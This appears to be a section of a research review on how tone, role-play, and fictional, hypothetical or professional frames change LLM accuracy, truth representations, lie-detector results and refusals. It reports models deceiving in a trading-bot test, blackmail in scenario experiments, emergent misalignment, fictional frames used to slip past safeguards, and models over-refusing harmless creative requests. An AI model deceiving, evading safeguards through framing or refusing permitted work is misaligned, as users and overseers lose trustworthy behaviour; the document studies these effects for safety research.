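| GPT-4o | 79.3 (threatening) to 81.3 (neutral) | 87.8 (neutral) to 89.0 (rude) |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2 (threatening) to 82.4 (neutral) | 86.2 (polite) to 87.0 (very rude) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 (neutral) to 90.7 (threatening) | 87.7 (rude) to 90.1 (neutral) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 (sycophantic) to 73.0 (polite) | 85.3 (rude) to 88.3 (neutral) |

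Between the May and July studies, neutral wording went from best to worst for GPT-4o and from worst to best for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the gaps of 11 and 12 points shrank to 3 points or less. Writing out their working may have kept the models from being distracted, or the length of the openings may have caused part of the differences in May. The July study changed both the working and the length, so it can't separate these explanations.

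According to Dobariya and Kumar, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found yet another pattern, with neutral or very friendly prompts generally doing better than very rude ones. The difference was significant only on some humanities questions, and only for the GPT and Llama models, not for Gemini.

Even the smaller gaps from July, between 0.8 and 3.0 points, are as large as most average effects of expert roles. The averages for Kassis's five system prompts, for example, differed by at most 0.9 points. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of tone, because it uses the best and worst of seven tones. Still, if someone adds "you are an expert chemist" and sees a gain of 2 points, a change of tone could have produced the same gain.

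The July study found a larger effect on the length of replies, which matters because providers charge by the token. In *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, a Fortune article from November 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Kumar as saying that rude and threatening language produces shorter replies and polite language longer ones. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the threatening opening produced the longest replies. The largest difference was 44.3%, between the polite and neutral openings on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The polite opening also asked the model to evaluate the question "carefully", while the neutral one asked for "the single letter" of the right option and the rude one told it not to give any extra text. The models may have been responding to these instructions rather than the tone.

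## Does a model in character lose track of what is true?

People usually assign an expert role to make a model more accurate, but some roles require it to say false things. A model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. The role may change only what the model says, while its internal activity still marks the claim as false, as an actor knows that a line is untrue. It may also change what the model represents as true.

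If the role changes only what the model says, the Aristotle answer contradicts the model's belief. By Ren and colleagues' definition, it is then a lie only if the model means to mislead. A truth probe should be able to flag the answer, and removing the role should restore the correct one. If the role also changes the model's internal representation of what is true, the answer is more like an honest mistake. A probe would then miss it, and the error could spread to the model's reasoning about other things.

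### Truthfulness as a property of the speaker

The idea that truthfulness depends on the prompt goes back to *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which tested GPT-3 with prompts that encouraged it to be more or less truthful. GPT-3's best score was 58%, the figure Andreas reports for the Professor Smith prompt. A human participant scored 94%.

Most of the gain in truthful answers must have come from uninformative ones. The benchmark counts "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers with the best prompt were both true and informative, and Lin and colleagues found that changing the prompt had no significant effect on that share. The prompt seems to have made GPT-3 more cautious without giving readers more correct information.

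In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model separates truth from falsehood by representing whether the current speaker is a truthful one. A model can learn to do this because truthful authors on the web share features such as a formal style. The researchers call this representation a truthful persona. In Alpaca, a small assistant model, a classifier given only the model's internal activity on the question could predict whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 0.65.

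Joshi and colleagues then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 164 others. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, although the training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, however, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. They also note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, a pattern a model could learn without becoming more truthful.

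### Fifteen characters with false beliefs

If a model's internal representation of truth depends partly on who is speaking, a mistaken speaker might change it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, Claude wrote 120 false claims that the character would have believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed the claim "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". The claims in both sets are now known to be false, so a truth probe that tracks only truth should treat them alike.

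The researchers trained their probe on 800 true and 800 false statements of simple facts. It scores each statement from the activity at its last token. They put the scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

A typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1.

They then put Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Qwen3-8B into character. The lightest methods were a system prompt describing the character and a series of up to 32 questions with biographical answers. A heavier method fine-tuned the model on 300 in-character answers. The heaviest, Open Character Training, also trained it on self-descriptions written as the character.

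With the system prompt, Llama answered every question about its name, birthplace and so on as the character. Using a probe, Sturgeon and colleagues still found little change in what the model represented as true. Fine-tuning on in-character answers made Llama adopt the identity almost as often (98.4%) and also had little effect on the probe's readings.

For comparison, they tested emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. They also challenged each model by writing a false claim into its previous turn and following it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama.

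| Training | Shift in probe score | Claim defended (%) | Claim used in later reasoning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The shift of 0.05, a twentieth of the distance from false to true, left the characters' false beliefs at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims the characters would also have accepted. The fine-tuned model often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character. It defended true claims 64.9% of the time, so it wasn't giving in to every challenge.

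The comparison with emergent misalignment involves different kinds of claims. The 0.05 is for claims such as Darwin's aether, whereas the 0.28 is for denials of historical atrocities and praise for those who committed them. The misaligned model's scores for neutral topics barely changed. Elsewhere, the paper also describes the Open Character Training figure as a difference between believed and rejected claims, which is a slightly different measure. But when the researchers trained characters with the same method and number of examples as the misaligned models, the misaligned models still changed more, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference.

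Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that a historical character is already available in the model, so a prompt can select it without changing the rest of the model. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that the ordinary assistant is one character among many. Open Character Training changed Llama more than prompting did. The trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and a retrained probe gave lower scores to truths that the character's era had rejected.

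### Why believed falsehoods fall less

The results do not show that a prompt leaves the representation of truth unchanged. The table gives the average change in raw probe score for each kind of claim when Llama took on a character.

| Kind of claim | System prompt | Fine-tuning on in-character answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False, but the character believed it | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| False, and the character rejected it | −1.88 | −1.67 |
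| True, and the character accepted it | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| True, but about the modern world | −1.73 | −1.18 |
| Obviously false in any era | −1.99 | −2.11 |
| True in any era | −2.38 | −2.55 |

Every kind of claim fell, including simple truths, which fell the most. It would be odd to conclude that playing Darwin makes a model doubt everything. Changes in the format of the prompt move the whole scale, so the differences between rows are more informative than the falls themselves. Sturgeon and colleagues measure the main difference as a protection gap:

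gap = change for falsehoods the character believed − change for falsehoods the character rejected

With the system prompt, the gap was −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97. At a deeper layer, it was 0.86 and positive for all 15 characters. The role therefore shifts the model's internal activity towards the particular falsehoods that the character believed. This qualifies the first reading, but the model is still far from representing those falsehoods as true.

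The gap is also hard to interpret as a belief. If a role raised the truth probe's scores for whatever the character believed, true claims that the character accepted should have held up as well as the falsehoods the character believed, but they fell further. Truths that the character would have denied did not fall significantly more than other truths. A separate classifier distinguished falsehoods the character believed from those the character rejected with 95.2% accuracy, using a direction in the model's activity almost unrelated to the truth probe's, so Llama can apparently represent what Darwin would endorse separately from what is true.

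On Llama, some of the gap comes from context that has little to do with the character. The gap was 0.88 with 32 biographical facts about the character in the prompt, 0.67 with facts about the other characters, and 0.33 with neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica. On Qwen, only the character's own biography produced a positive gap.

The results also depend on the choice of layer and probe. The scores in the table come from layer 30, where the researchers found that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on statements in chat format. At layer 56, the probe ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time, so the 0.86 gap is better evidence. But when they retrained the probe on the fine-tuned model's activity and used the calibrated scale, the gap for fine-tuning at layer 56 was −0.03. The evidence for a small protective effect is therefore stronger for prompts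 than for fine-tuning.

### When a conversation builds the role

A role that develops over several turns can have a much larger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate factual from non-factual yes-or-no answers in Gemma 3 27B. They included examples from an "opposite day" game, in which the model had to answer wrongly, so that the classifier would not merely track which answer the prompt called for.

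They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, and its internal representation of the answers reversed, so that the classifier labelled the false answers as factual. Accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%, and their representation stayed largely intact. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the representation shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun had very little effect.

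Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversals to role-play rather than a lasting change in knowledge, and the swings between speakers support this explanation. But the result is some evidence against the idea that role-play changes only what a model says, because in these conversations the internal representation also changed with the role.

The conflict with the results for historical characters may come from differences in set-up. Sturgeon and colleagues scored isolated statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues scored answers in the model's own turn, after it had seemingly defended the same position several times. The models and classifiers also differed. Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, and the right answers about consciousness are open to dispute, though those about chakras are less so. A single system prompt may leave factual knowledge mostly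 intact while a long conversation reorganises it around the role, but neither study compared the two conditions on the same model.

### Role-play in honesty tests

Ren and colleagues left obvious role-play out of MASK, their honesty test, but the remaining prompts can still look like fiction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a MASK prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The President asks whether the documents are still secure after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze, as if writing a story.

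MASK would count that reply as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues argue that the model may instead have been writing fiction, without intending to mislead anyone. Most of the models they asked judged most groups of MASK prompts to be far less plausible than prompts from real developers. This gives their argument some support, but asking about plausibility could have made the models notice the artificial setting.

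The same problem affects a popular test in which a model manages investments as a trading bot called Alpha, acts on an illegal tip and then hides this from its manager. The model could be planning to deceive, or it could be playing the part faithfully. A detector that flags the concealment might be recognising the performance, and so might not recognise a model deceiving its real user.

A prompt might also change the belief that the researchers use as their reference point. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini "You are Qwen", which is another company's model, they found it very difficult to get it to stop claiming to be Qwen. "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have this effect. After the MASK scenarios, an instruction to stop role-playing almost always brought back Gemini's real identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that "You are Qwen" may have changed what the model believed about itself,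 in which case its false answer was not a lie. The model could also have persisted because it follows its system prompt closely, but the weaker effect of "Pretend" counts against that explanation.

Smith and colleagues object that looking only for statements the model represents as false, regardless of intent, leaves the status of fiction unresolved. A character might truthfully describe an event that happened only in the story, and it is unclear whether a detector should call that false. Researchers would also still need to know what the model believes in that context. A mismatch between a model's answer and a probe's output is not enough to establish a lie either. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) had already questioned that inference in *Cognitive Dissonance*.

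### Testing lie detectors on characters

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid the question of what the character believes by using the ordinary assistant's answer as the standard. On their definition, a model lies whenever it contradicts what it consistently says as a helpful assistant. A flat-earther's answer therefore counts as a lie even if the user asked for the character. Their reason is practical, since a false answer can do the same harm whatever caused it, but the definition no longer separates deception from acting.

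They had three models answer about 1,500 questions, once as the assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 responses. The 15 characters included a conspiracy theorist, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The models wrote these falsehoods themselves, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues supplied the statements. (The latter also rescored their statements in the assistant's turn and found no significant difference, but those were still not the model's own words.)

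The researchers then tested eight earlier probes and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers higher. Most did well at first, but the true answers always followed the assistant prompt and the false ones a character prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. To remove that clue, the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt. The table shows selected results for Llama-3.3-70B.

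| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
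| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The compliance test helps explain the failures. In one example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the test compared the correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". Most of the earlier probes favoured the wrong answer. Models normally learn to be honest, so in ordinary training data a false statement also breaches instructions. When a model is in character, the false statement follows instructions, so a probe that has learned to detect disobedience reverses true and false.

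von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe partly on questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, which broke the link between truth and compliance. Its perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising, but its 0.976 on the character test is good evidence that Llama still carries information about the true answer while playing someone who denies it. It doesn't show that Llama uses that information when it writes. The researchers also warn that their probe may fail on longer conversations or because of other confounds, and fictional characters gave it the most trouble.

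Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), who introduced the "Did you lie?" probe in the paper *Did you lie?*, accept that some role-play prompts may make a model sincerely adopt a false belief. To get clearer cases of lying, they trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only replies where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Three detectors that did not read this reasoning had median balanced accuracies (0.5 is chance) of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained liars. A high score on prompted lies, many of which involve playing a part, is weak evidence that a detector would catch a lie a model had learned to tell in training.

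### Detecting a role by its words

Role-play can also help to build a lie detector, not just to test one. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, had four models play deceptive and honest characters and subtracted the average internal activity of one group from that of the other:

persona direction = average activity in deceptive roles − average activity in honest roles

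The further a reply's activity is along this direction, the more likely the detector is to call the reply a lie. On Llama-3.3-70B, the main version of the detector did well at ranking lies above honest replies across a varied benchmark. The hardest lies to detect were those in which the model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it had shown elsewhere that it knew. A version built from roles that concerned knowledge flagged 88% of these lies but also 95% of honest denials, so it had mostly learned to detect denials, whether or not they were true.

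To remove this clue, they compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all of which read "I do not know the answer." The three main persona directions had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.72, no better than directions chosen at random, which reached 0.733 on the same replies.

A second detector, the knowledge direction, came from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. Al Zami and colleagues wrote the same denials after both, so the wording of the replies could not distinguish the two kinds of question. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical Llama replies. It also beat the random directions on Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), but not on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. Even where it succeeded, the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect a question's subject and not just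 whether the model knows the answer.

A detector can score lies higher than honest answers on average and still be of little use for monitoring. When the researchers set the cutoff so that only 1% of each dataset's honest answers would be flagged, none of the six detectors they checked caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

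## Do fictional, hypothetical and professional frames change refusals?

A false statement in a story need not mislead anyone, because readers know that a character is speaking. But if the character correctly explains how to open a lock, the explanation also works on real locks. Crime fiction is still legitimate, and most of it contains nothing a criminal could use, so a model that refuses every story about burglary fails many writers. If it accepts anything called a story, however, it will give instructions that it would refuse if asked directly. Some people use fictional frames to get round a model's safeguards, and they sometimes succeed.

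A fall in refusals is therefore not always an error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones when people ask plainly, but 70% and 2% when they present the request as fiction. Then d′, which Gupta and Tanwisuth used to measure how well refusals separate the two kinds of request, rises from 2.12 to 2.58. The model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones better, although it also lets more harmful ones through. Researchers need both pairs of numbers to judge a frame, but most studies report only one.

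### What the developers' rules say

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules are at the top, and neither developers nor users can override them. They mostly forbid the model to contribute to catastrophic risks, direct physical harm or breaches of the law. Guidelines are at the bottom, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. A fictional frame in a user's message has only the user's authority, so it can change the language of a scene but can't lift a root rule. Quoted text has no authority by default, so the model shouldn't treat one character's orders to another in a pasted script as instructions to itself.

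OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, supported people's freedom to "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". The October 2026 version, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values, one of which is minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that means respecting firm boundaries and taking account of foreseeable consequences. A new subsection covers how the model should use context to work out what people intend. These two aims can conflict when a user asks for a crime story. The context may suggest that the user is a novelist, but providing a working method has the same consequences whichever character explains it.

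Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines and the order of authority essentially unchanged. Mowshowitz also quotes a root-level rule that limits one kind of hypothetical frame. Under this rule, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the prompt describes the task as a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. The rule applies to actions such as deleting a file, not to what a character says in a story. Mowshowitz objects that it should cover all effects of an action, not only side effects.

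Anthropic's constitution distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, so a model isn't lying when it voices a character, but the character's words could still help someone do harm. A professional frame such as "As a nurse" is also hard to judge, because the claim is relevant if it is true, but Claude can't check it.

These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect it, so the rules can't show how often a frame changes what a model does.

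### Real and hypothetical versions of the same request

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 2,587 pairs of prompts. Each pair presented the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. The model is one of the two distilled models that refused almost nothing in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

| Type of reply | Presented as real (%) | Presented as hypothetical (%) |
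| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear refusal | 16.5 | 10.7 |
| Soft refusal | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Compliance | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| Ambiguous | 72.1 | 77.6 |

Clear refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points, or about 150 requests. Ambiguous replies increased by nearly as much, and compliance hardly changed.

Nayan and colleagues also report that replies changed from refusal to compliance about twice as often as they changed the other way. Total compliance rose by only a few requests, though, so the ratio is less worrying than it sounds. Either such changes were rare or a similar number of replies moved from compliance to ambiguity. We can't tell which, because they report the ratio without the counts.

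The bigger problem is that nearly three-quarters of the replies were ambiguous, a category that also includes replies that did not refuse. If many of them contained what the prompt had asked for, the compliance figures understate the harm done by the hypothetical frame, but if most were vague, the frame did very little harm.

The experiment also had no version without a frame, so the gap could arise because "hypothetical" made the model less careful or because "real" made it more careful. A second experiment by the same team gives some support to the second explanation. It put 200 harmful requests to 35 models in their original wording and in four frames, and a judge model scored a large sample of the replies. Average compliance was 18.0% with the original wording and 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real. A warning that a grader would assess the reply had a similar effect.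 With the two remaining frames, one academic and one deceptive, the average was 18.1%.

Some frames had large effects on individual models that don't show up in the averages. For example, describing the situation as hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30.1 points. But compliance changed significantly from the original wording in only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and frame, rising in some and falling in others. When the researchers scored responses by looking for keywords instead of using a judge model, they found only one significant effect.

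As a control, Nayan and colleagues compared identical copies of 120 harmless prompts and found an average change of 0.14 points. The largest change was 0.83 points, or one prompt in 120. They take this as evidence that the frames caused the shifts on harmful requests. The control does show that their software added little noise. But because the compared prompts were identical, it can't show whether a hypothetical frame changes the refusal of harmless requests, which users and developers would also want to know.

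### A debate coach and a political campaign

A frame can also state a purpose. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to reply to 80 claims with three kinds of bad argument: whataboutism (pointing to someone else's wrongdoing), ad hominem (attacking the person who made the claim) and red herring (changing the subject). The claims ranged from "Argentina won the 2022 FIFA World Cup" to "The Earth is flat".

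The prompts used seven frames. Four asked for a specific fallacy: a plain request, a request from someone running a political campaign, a request to act as a debate coach preparing examples for students, and a request that openly stated an intention to manipulate. A fifth let the model choose among the three fallacies. The last two named no fallacy and asked the model to deflect the claim, one of them for political purposes. Each model answered every prompt five times, which gave 23,990 usable replies. The table shows the share of these replies that were refusals.

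| Frame | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Grok 4.3 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 37.6 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Political campaign | 85.2 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Debate coach | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Intention to manipulate | 66.2 | 99.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Choice of fallacy | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| No fallacy named, neutral | 67.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
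| No fallacy named, political | 72.0 | 90.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Claude and GPT refused far more often when the prompt stated a political or manipulative purpose. DeepSeek and Grok did not, although their refusal rates were far from the maximum. Claude refused the political campaign more often than it refused the person who admitted wanting to manipulate people, so the badness of the stated intention doesn't fully explain its refusals.

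The coaching frame brought refusals close to zero, but the models did not do quite what the campaigner had asked. Depending on the model, between 89.2% and 99.1% of replies named the fallacy alongside the example. Naming it helps students recognise the trick and makes the example less ready to use in a debate, a difference that counting only refusals would miss. The label offers limited protection, since anyone can delete it and keep the argument. Kanke leaves open whether labelled answers lead to less harm.

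GPT-5.5 produced unlabelled fallacies, without disclaimers, in 48.9% of its replies to prompts that didn't name a fallacy and in 9.1% of its replies to prompts that did. A vague request was therefore more likely than an educational one to get usable manipulation from this model. Claude was more cautious with vague prompts, refusing 69.8% of them, compared with 43.8% of the prompts that named a fallacy.

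Kanke found that the subject of the claim mattered much less than the frame. Across the 80 claims, the average refusal rate ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%. It makes sense for the stated purpose to count for more than the topic here, because a silly argument about the World Cup isn't dangerous information and most of the potential harm lies in how someone uses it. A request for a working weapon would be a very different test, so these results don't mean that models ignore content in general.

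The frames also changed several things at once, as Kanke points out, including the model's role, the format of the answer and whether the prompt named a target. Ad hominem requests had to name an opponent, the fictional Jordan Ivanov. When asked plainly, Claude and GPT refused nearly all of these requests but accepted most of the others. The coaching frame removed those refusals even though Jordan Ivanov was still the target. But it combined a role with an educational purpose, so we can't tell from the result which of the two removed the refusals. The two judge models agreed on 98.9% of refusals, but no human checked a sample of their labels.

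### Speaking as someone or about them

Changing only the grammatical person of a prompt sometimes changes whether a model answers. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) put 864 survey questions to 26 models and compared their answers with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine of the questions covered sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, religious tolerance and the acceptance of gay people.

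The researchers asked each question with no assigned identity, in character ("Imagine you are", followed by a nationality) and in the third person (how an average person of that nationality would respond). They scored each answer by its distance from the national average:

score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / width of the scale

If the survey average is 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 3, it scores 1 − 0.4/3, or 0.87.

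Fully post-trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. On the sensitive questions, putting the model in character raised refusals, while asking in the third person lowered them. The third-person frame also improved accuracy 2.6 times as much as the in-character frame did. On the harmless questions, the frame made little difference. A plausible reason for the gap on sensitive questions is that "Imagine you are" invites the model to express a disputed opinion itself, while the third-person version asks for a fact about other people's opinions.

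Zahraei and colleagues argue that the frame changes which answers a model gives but not its underlying knowledge. To test this, they examined the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers when it refused. The answers implied by those probabilities scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the sensitive questions that the models answered freely. This comparison isn't conclusive because the two sets of questions differed, and some questions may have been easier.

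Better evidence comes from changing the model's internal activity. Strengthening or weakening a pattern associated with refusal moved the refusal rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. With the pattern removed, the model gave the answer that its probabilities had already favoured, which means it had the knowledge even when it refused to answer.

A frame can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. On nine of the 29 sensitive questions, most of them about gender equality, the models answered readily but inaccurately, and the researchers expect only better training data to help. Where the third-person frame improved the average answer, it also made the distribution of answers less realistic. Its distance from the human distribution rose from 0.435 to 0.451, because asking about an average person left out much of the disagreement within each country.

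When the researchers used a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the difference in average accuracy between refused and answered questions disappeared. They take this to mean that the effect is limited to subjects that safety training targets directly. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered refusals for in-character prompts and raised them for third-person ones, so the advantage of the third person may be smaller in other languages.

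### When the model answers but reads more into the request

A refusal rate can miss the effect of a professional frame entirely, because the model may answer every time but treat the user differently. In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) studied how far models read emotional or psychological problems into ambiguous messages. They wrote 653 messages in six versions: one plain, and five framed as record-keeping, a search for understanding, an institutional matter, a question of liability or a request to a supportive adviser. None of the messages mentioned self-harm or an explicit crisis.

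They tested seven small open models and sorted the replies by whether they stayed close to what the user had said or went further, in some cases almost to a diagnosis. The record-keeping frame produced the most over-interpretation, with a rate of 63% in Gemma-9B and 46% in Qwen-0.5B. The institutional frame had no significant effect overall. In the team's regression, the coefficient for record-keeping was 1.81, which multiplies the odds of over-interpretation by about six if the plain version is the point of comparison. (One sentence in the paper describes the rate for record-keeping as lower, but the rates and the rest of the text contradict it.)

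This effect is large, given that the user's concern stayed the same. It may not always be a mistake, because someone who asks for a formal record may want the model to summarise the person's state of mind, which calls for more interpretation than a supportive reply does. The line between supportive and excessive interpretation is a matter of judgement, and a psychologist on the team reviewed only some of the labels. Still, a user who writes in the style of a case note could get something close to a diagnosis, when the same model would have answered more cautiously if they had described the worry in plain words.

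### Harmless fiction that models refuse

Models also refuse creative requests that carry no real risk. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested models on tasks from interactive story and game design, such as writing dialogue, inventing puzzles and drawing maps. GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5 rejected four prompts as dangerous "cyber content": two puzzles, a system of game rules and a plot that had to fit an existing outline. The classification did not change over several attempts.

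Some refusals in the benchmark disappeared when the researchers tried again. For others, they had to state that the content was fictitious, which is a legitimate use of a fictional frame. They don't report which refusals this statement resolved or how often it worked. They attribute the refusals to the developers' new safety filters. If a filter stopped the request before the model answered, the statement may have changed the filter's decision rather than the model's.

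Sonnet 5, the model grading the results, also refused to rate Gemini 3.5 Flash's answer to one of the puzzle tasks under two of the four grading prompts, so Koenitz and colleagues had to keep the ratings from an earlier model. Such refusals can distort benchmarks as well as frustrate writers.

The researchers also encountered a refusal unrelated to danger, when a reasoning model treated a request to invent something as a question of fact. Asked about a game character's childhood fear of bananas, the model replied that it knew of no such game and didn't want to make things up. The researchers solved the problem by giving it the role of a narrative designer who was inventing the content.

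## Does the model behave differently when it takes the scene for a story or a test?

A frame could change a model's behaviour for at least three reasons. The model may be continuing the text as such texts usually go, so that a thriller's villain behaves like a villain. It may treat the frame as permission. Or it may infer that nothing real is at stake, so that threatening an invented person harms nobody.

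How well an experiment predicts a model's behaviour in real settings depends on why the model acted as it did. If it blackmails an executive only because it identifies him as fictional, the result is a poor guide to how it would act in a real company. If it is continuing a story pattern, a real inbox that resembles a thriller could set off the same behaviour.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change one thing at a time:

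| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genre | The kind of text, with the same instructions and stakes | The model follows the pattern of the text |
| Permission | Who allows or forbids the act, with the same text and stakes | The model changes course when someone with authority does |
| Stakes | Whether the consequences are real, with the same text and instructions | The model behaves better once it believes they are real |

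The stakes test is the hardest to run because the model has to believe the claim about the stakes. Suspecting a test also differs from recognising a story, because a test has a real grader. Nayan and colleagues found that a warning about a grader made the models they tested more cautious.

### Bad advice as a pattern or as a document

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, changed the kind of text while keeping almost everything else the same. They studied emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads to unrelated questions. Either training or examples in a prompt can cause it.

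Each prompt contained eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports. In one version, the advice appeared as an assistant's answers to eight questions, followed by a new question with the answer left blank. In the other, the same advice appeared word for word as documents to consult, without the original questions. The researchers drew the new question from a set of 64, of which 35 had nothing to do with money, danger, health or crime. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the replies, and coherent replies that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment counted as misaligned.

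The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro and ten sets of examples for each subject. With the financial advice, 30.6% of replies were misaligned after the question-and-answer version and 0.6% after the documents. With the sports advice, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gaps were almost as large on the 35 unrelated questions, and human raters who didn't know which version had produced each reply found similar gaps. For example, one user felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home after the question-and-answer version, but suggested learning a few phrases of the language after the documents.

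A further experiment presented one set of financial advice to Gemini in several ways.

| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned replies (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Questions and answers, with the next answer left blank | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as case reports | 0.8 |
| Log of an assistant's earlier replies | 3.9 |
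| The same log, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3 |
| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0 |

Stakes can't easily explain these differences, because the prompts didn't vary in whether the consequences were real. The first row supports the genre explanation, since that prompt never told Gemini to imitate anything. But a blank after eight answers in the same style is close to an instruction to imitate them, and Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction-following would predict the same results. Gemini gave no misaligned replies when they told it to imitate safe documents of matching length.

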